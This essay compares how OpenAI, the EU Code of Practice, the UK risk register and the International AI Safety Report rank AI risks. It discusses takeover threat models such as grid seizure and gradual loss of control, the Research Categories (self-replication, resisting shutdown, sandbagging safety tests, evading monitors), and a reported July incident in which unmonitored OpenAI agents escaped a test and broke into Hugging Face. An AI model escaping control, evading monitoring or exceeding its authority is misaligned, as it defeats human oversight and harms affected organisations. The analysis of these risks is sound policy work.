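- *Incident reporting.* A company that has to report an agent's break-in warns other companies this month and adds to the record that forecasters need. New York's RAISE Act would require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). California's SB 53 also covers models that might evade their developer's control.
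- *Limits on agents' access.* An agent that books travel doesn't need the password to the payroll system. Without the password it can do less damage by mistake, and an agent that did want power would have less to start from.
- *Clear liability.* If the owner of an agent must pay for the damage it does, the owner has a reason to test it, and the victim knows whom to sue.

None of the three works equally well for both kinds of harm. The New York and California laws apply to large developers, so a welfare office that used a simple scoring program and wrongly cut off 300 families would not have to report it under them. Liability depends on a defendant who can pay and a court that can make it pay, so it works better for a car crash than for a lasting seizure of control. Some laws also reduce liability. Utah, for instance, gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a legal defence if they maintain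 a governance policy.

Comparing such a measure with others means adding up its benefits across the rows of the ranking. Suppose limits on access would cost $10 million a year and prevent damage equal to 5 deaths under (a). If $10 million spent elsewhere would save one life, the limits are worth having even for someone who puts the chance of takeover at zero. A person who takes (e) seriously will want stricter limits, and the two will argue about the extra cost, but they can introduce the first set in the meantime.

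### Resilience and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor based a policy on this kind of agreement in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society about as much, and as slowly, as electricity did. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think hospitals, courts and firms will slow the spread of AI in the same way, which gives people time to find and correct faults.

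They want governments to aim for resilience, which means taking steps before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. In phishing, for example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse will not work well. Email filters and browsers are better places for the defence, and they stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and better public capacity to measure risks. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of letting only a few organisations build powerful models, because each of those organisations would become a single point of failure.

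The July break-in at Hugging Face partly supports them, since Hugging Face locked the agents out before OpenAI realised the agents were its own. But no downstream filter would have corrected the mistakes at OpenAI that let the agents out.

Critics at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, dispute the comparison with electricity. They argue that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, as doctors and lawyers did when they began using chatbots on their own. They add that AI could speed up AI research inside the companies that build it, which don't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt it. If they are right, there will be less time to correct faults, and resilience will lose much of its advantage.

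Resilience also requires that people survive and are able to recover. It suits harms such as a blackout, a fraud or a bad batch of benefit decisions. It could also help against the early steps of a gradual loss of control, for instance if a ministry kept enough staff to work without its software. It offers little against an outcome that people cannot reverse, though Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such outcomes are too speculative to base policy on.

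That answer matters most for one group of their proposals, which would not serve both sides. They recommend more competition among AI developers, including the open release of models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control if anyone builds one, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Someone who puts the chance of a sudden seizure of power at one in 10 million a year can accept that risk for better defences against fraud, but the same release looks reckless to someone who puts the chance at one in 1,000 a year.

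## Ranking criteria used by companies and governments

Companies and governments often write down how they decide which AI risks to work on first. OpenAI lists tests that a risk must pass. The European Union names four risks and tells companies to look for others. The British government places scenarios on a grid, and an international panel of experts sorts risks by type and describes the evidence for each. Only the British grid comes close to ranking by expected harm. A concern ranked high in one scheme can be missing from another.

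### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities of its models the company measures and guards against. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, gives the closest attention to what it calls Tracked Categories. An ability belongs there if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
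- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: a plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could currently bring about the outcome on that scale, at that cost or with that sort of attacker. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline.
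- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

A risk either passes or fails each criterion, and none of the criteria measures how likely the harm is. A path with one chance in ten and a path with one chance in ten million both count as plausible if someone can describe them. A disaster that kills 5,000 people and one that kills everybody both count as severe. Like the earlier screening procedure, the criteria therefore select risks without ranking them. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* said explicitly that catastrophic risk included existential risk. Version 2 leaves that out of its definition of severe harm, although any existential catastrophe would easily exceed its threshold.

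The abilities that qualify are helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold, at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it requires them even during development. For AI research, one way to reach Critical is to produce an advance like the one from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to its successor o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI warns that its systems could then improve too fast for it to oversee, and mentions the risk of humans losing control of them.

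OpenAI puts most of the other abilities a takeover would require in a second tier, the Research Categories, which it studies but hasn't set thresholds for. They include acting for long periods without direction, deliberately doing badly on safety tests, undermining safeguards, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI kept replication and long-range autonomy in this tier on the grounds that nobody had worked out in enough detail how they would cause severe harm. The replication category also excludes any harm that relies on a tracked ability, so a takeover by hacking would come under cybersecurity.

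OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company that sells the models therefore also decides which risks count. Outsiders can't always tell who is doing the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

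### A benefits scandal and a seized power grid

One near-term harm and one takeover scenario illustrate how the criteria work. In the first, a program wrongly cuts off benefits to 300,000 people over three years, and they lose an average of $5,000 each (these figures are invented). In the second, taken from the earlier forecast, an AI system seizes a large country's power supply and keeps it for at least a year.

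| Criterion | Wrongly stopped benefits | Seized power supply |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. Officials only have to follow a program that makes many errors. | Arguable. The earlier screening passed a short seizure but put a year-long one on hold. |
| Measurable | Yes. Testers can compare its decisions with correct ones. | Partly. They can test hacking and resistance to shutdown, but not how a country would respond. |
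| Severe | No. The total is $1.5 billion. | Yes |
| Net new | No. Australia's Robodebt scheme did something similar with crude averaging. | Yes. Hackers have cut off power for hours, but nobody has held a grid for a year. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. People miss the money at once. | Yes. So would the first blackout be. |

The benefits program does not meet the criteria for severity or novelty. A hundred such scandals would do $150 billion of damage and might meet the severity criterion, but the harm would still not be new. Requiring novelty makes sense for a company deciding what its own products add to the world's dangers, but less sense for a government, whose citizens suffer the same harm whether or not an older program could have caused it.

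The seizure could meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI would probably divide it among hacking, self-improvement and the research categories. A gradual loss of human control would fail the "measurable" criterion, which requires tests of what a model can do, because no such test shows whether a ministry could still work without its software. The loss might meet the last criterion, because it would be irremediable by the end, but a risk has to meet all five.

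A company does need something like this criterion, because it can't set a threshold for an ability it can't test, and it is poorly placed to count the officials in a ministry. But when a company can't measure a risk in a model, that is a reason to give the job to somebody else. Readers can easily mistake the company's inability to measure the risk for a finding that the risk is small.

### What OpenAI left out, and what critics said

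Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework stopped tracking persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the new criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with them through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

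In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. The LessWrong copy argues that society could not cope with such a model however it responded, and that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. This is a good objection to how OpenAI applied its criteria. A model that persuasive would plausibly pose a new and severe risk, and its absence today is no reason to leave that risk off a list intended for future models.

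In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch made a different complaint. It praised version 2 for taking seriously the risk of misaligned models inside the company, but said that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

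### Whether OpenAI has rewritten the framework

In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than the current framework and "will evolve" it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this more strongly, as a rewrite of rules that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

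OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, then placed the model at Critical under the existing thresholds. The post linked to OpenAI's announcement of the April 2025 version, so the expected update did not come first. OpenAI had slowed Astra's development and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, but version 2 contains no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check that judgement. Its only provision is that development should halt until OpenAI has specified one.

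OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new version by the end of November. The announcements from 7 October to 9 November listed on its *Safety* page don't include one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, groups safeguards by stage, from isolated environments during research to protection against misuse after release. So the five criteria of April 2025 still appear to be in force, though OpenAI could have changed its internal practice without publishing the change.

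OpenAI also ranked its own activities badly that summer. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. According to Constantin, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Since low-ranked work was not monitored at all, OpenAI had no monitoring that could reveal the mistake. It now requires monitoring for all such tests and training with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

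### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, its main law on AI. Signing is voluntary, but the law also applies to companies that don't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to be one of them.

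A risk can get onto a company's list in two ways. The code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory to that chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other risks, starting with a list of those their model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They then ask whether each risk comes from the model's most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through products built on the model. They also consider how quickly the harm would occur, whether it would set off other harms, and whether anyone could reverse it. Each company does this assessment itself, supervised by the European Commission's AI Office.

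Loss of control is therefore always included, and nobody has to show first that it is likely. The code defines it, in essence, as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition covers a sudden seizure of control and an agent that works around an order to stop, but not the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which every system does what its owner asked while people gradually lose their influence. A company could still list that process as a risk to society as a whole, if it chose to look for it.

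OpenAI's public summary suggests that the second route adds little so far. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document is meant to meet both the EU code and a Californian law, and it covers only the code's four specified risks. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework requires economic damage at least a hundred times larger.

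Manipulation is back on this list after OpenAI's own criteria excluded it a year earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory, and thinks watching for misuse after release will often work better than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI therefore has two lists of serious AI risks, and whether a list includes manipulation depends on who asked for it.

The same document divides loss of control into three tiers:

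| Tier | What the model can do alone | How well it can deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complex tasks, but below the level of an expert | Only in narrow situations where a tester has strongly prompted it |
| 2 | Long and complex tasks, about as well as an expert | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including checks on its written reasoning |
| 3 | Most complex projects, better than the best experts, for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

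OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement. The tiers describe one model's abilities, whereas the July attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing what they had found. An assessor who tested a single agent could miss what a large group would do.

Several of the legislators who had negotiated the AI Act were among the code's main critics. In March 2025, they objected that a draft made it optional to assess risks such as discrimination. The final text partly addresses this objection by requiring signatories to consider fundamental rights when they search for further risks. But the full assessment applies to discrimination only if a company concludes that it is a systemic risk of its model, while loss of control needs no such finding. The code therefore puts some fears about the future ahead of a harm that is already happening. This is defensible if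 other parts of the AI Act deal with discrimination, as its rules on high-risk uses are supposed to, but the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 and August 2028.

### The British risk register

The UK's National Risk Register, which covers far more than AI, is the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that could seriously disrupt the country, such as floods and terrorist attacks. For each risk, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version they consider plausible after discarding highly unlikely variations. They score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The impact score includes deaths as well as harms such as economic damage and the loss of essential services.

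| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

The likelihood score covers a two-year period for deliberate attacks and a five-year period for all other scenarios. The likelihood and severity scores place each scenario on a five-by-five grid, which makes it easy to spot those in the top right corner that are both likely and severe.

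The grid can't show why someone might worry more about a takeover than about a more likely disaster, such as a heatwave that kills 1,500 people. At the illustrative probability of one in 10,000 a year used earlier, a sudden seizure of control has a five-year probability of about 0.05%, which gets the lowest likelihood score. Its impact score is 5, the same as the heatwave's, because the scale doesn't distinguish between events that kill more than 1,000 people.

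The result also depends on which scenario the officials write. Suppose one official imagines a faulty AI system that misdirects ambulances for a day and causes 30 deaths, with a five-year probability of 10%. Another imagines software that locks engineers out of the power grid for a week and causes 2,000 deaths, with a probability of 0.5%. Counting only deaths, the first scenario scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and the second scores 2 and 5. Either official could label the entry "AI failure" and defend it as a reasonable worst case.

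The register's 2023 edition classed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuing problem that wears down the country's economy, society or security, and did not place it on the grid. The January 2025 edition concentrated on sudden emergencies and again had no separate scenario for AI. Six months later, the government published a *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which includes AI and describes how chronic risks might develop and make emergencies more likely. Treating chronic risks separately suits a gradual loss of control better than a grid would. It also means that the government does not have to rank that loss against emergencies such as floods.

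AI can still affect the register without having its own entry. The register includes cyberattacks and a failure of the national electricity network, so if AI makes attacks on the network easier, officials can raise the likelihood they assign to those entries. This avoids counting the same blackout twice. But an AI agent that does damage without an attacker directing it doesn't obviously belong with cyberattacks. A two-year or five-year window also leaves out anything expected in 2040.

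Reviewers have criticised the method for years. In 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended looking further ahead and considering several scenarios for each risk. The government responded by extending the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. In 2024, the first report of the UK's COVID-19 inquiry found that planners had still relied too much on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and so were poorly prepared for a different virus. The planners had prepared for a disease they did not expect to stop from spreading, and gave too little thought to one they might have contained.

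### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 and again chaired by Yoshua Bengio, informs governments but doesn't recommend policies. It divides risks into three types. Misuse includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI, even when it works, and include effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

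For each risk, the report describes the evidence and its gaps. Some harms, such as the use of AI in scams, are well documented. According to the report, existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, and experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. The later break-in at Hugging Face adds a kind of evidence the report lacked, but doesn't refute it.

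The classification treats a sudden seizure of control as a malfunction and places a gradual loss of control mostly among the systemic risks, where the report covers overreliance on AI and possible job losses. Of the four schemes, this one leaves the most room for the gradual form of subjugation, because a risk can be included without a malfunctioning model or a single disaster. However, the report doesn't rank the risks or combine likelihood with severity. A minister who reads it still faces the evidence dilemma, and has to decide without its help whether preventing well-documented scams deserves more money than preventing a poorly documented takeover.

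### The five concerns in the four schemes

The next table shows where each concern from the earlier ranking would fall under each scheme. None of the schemes uses this list, so the placements are judgements based on the published criteria.

| Concern | OpenAI's framework | EU code | UK register | International report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An agent exceeds its authority | Only if the harm could be severe, usually under hacking | Loss of control | No clear place without an attacker | Malfunction |
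| (b) A weapon or vehicle kills by misclassification | Out: too few deaths per event | Mostly out: it covers general-purpose models, and the Act exempts military uses | Only if it causes a major accident | Malfunction |
| (c) Nobody is answerable | Out: too small and not new | Possible, as a risk to fundamental rights | Out | No separate category |
| (d) People gradually lose control | Out: not measurable in a model | Possible, as a risk to society | A chronic risk, without a score | Mostly systemic |
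| (e) A system suddenly seizes control | Split between tracked and research categories | Loss of control | No entry | Malfunction |

Misclassification ranked first among present harms in the earlier ranking by expected harm, but three of the four schemes barely cover it. A reasonable defense is that transport regulators and the laws of war already do. That defense is weaker for concern (c), because the lack of an authority is part of the harm. Users of these schemes should therefore ask which other body handles the harms a scheme omits, and check that this body knows it is responsible for them.

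### A proposal to rank control first

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI called on the leading developers to agree on industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which they could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control ...".

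This puts loss of human control ahead of other concerns more clearly than the April 2025 criteria did. It also moves the decision from one company's leaders to a common standard, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. Such a standard could also protect the companies that already lead, and its effects would depend heavily on who enforced it.

People Matters reports that OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. But a low score doesn't show whether a model will stop when told to. OpenAI allows for this by basing its first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

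Neither measure would detect a gradual loss of control, which can happen even when the software is no smarter than the officials who use it and they can monitor it easily.
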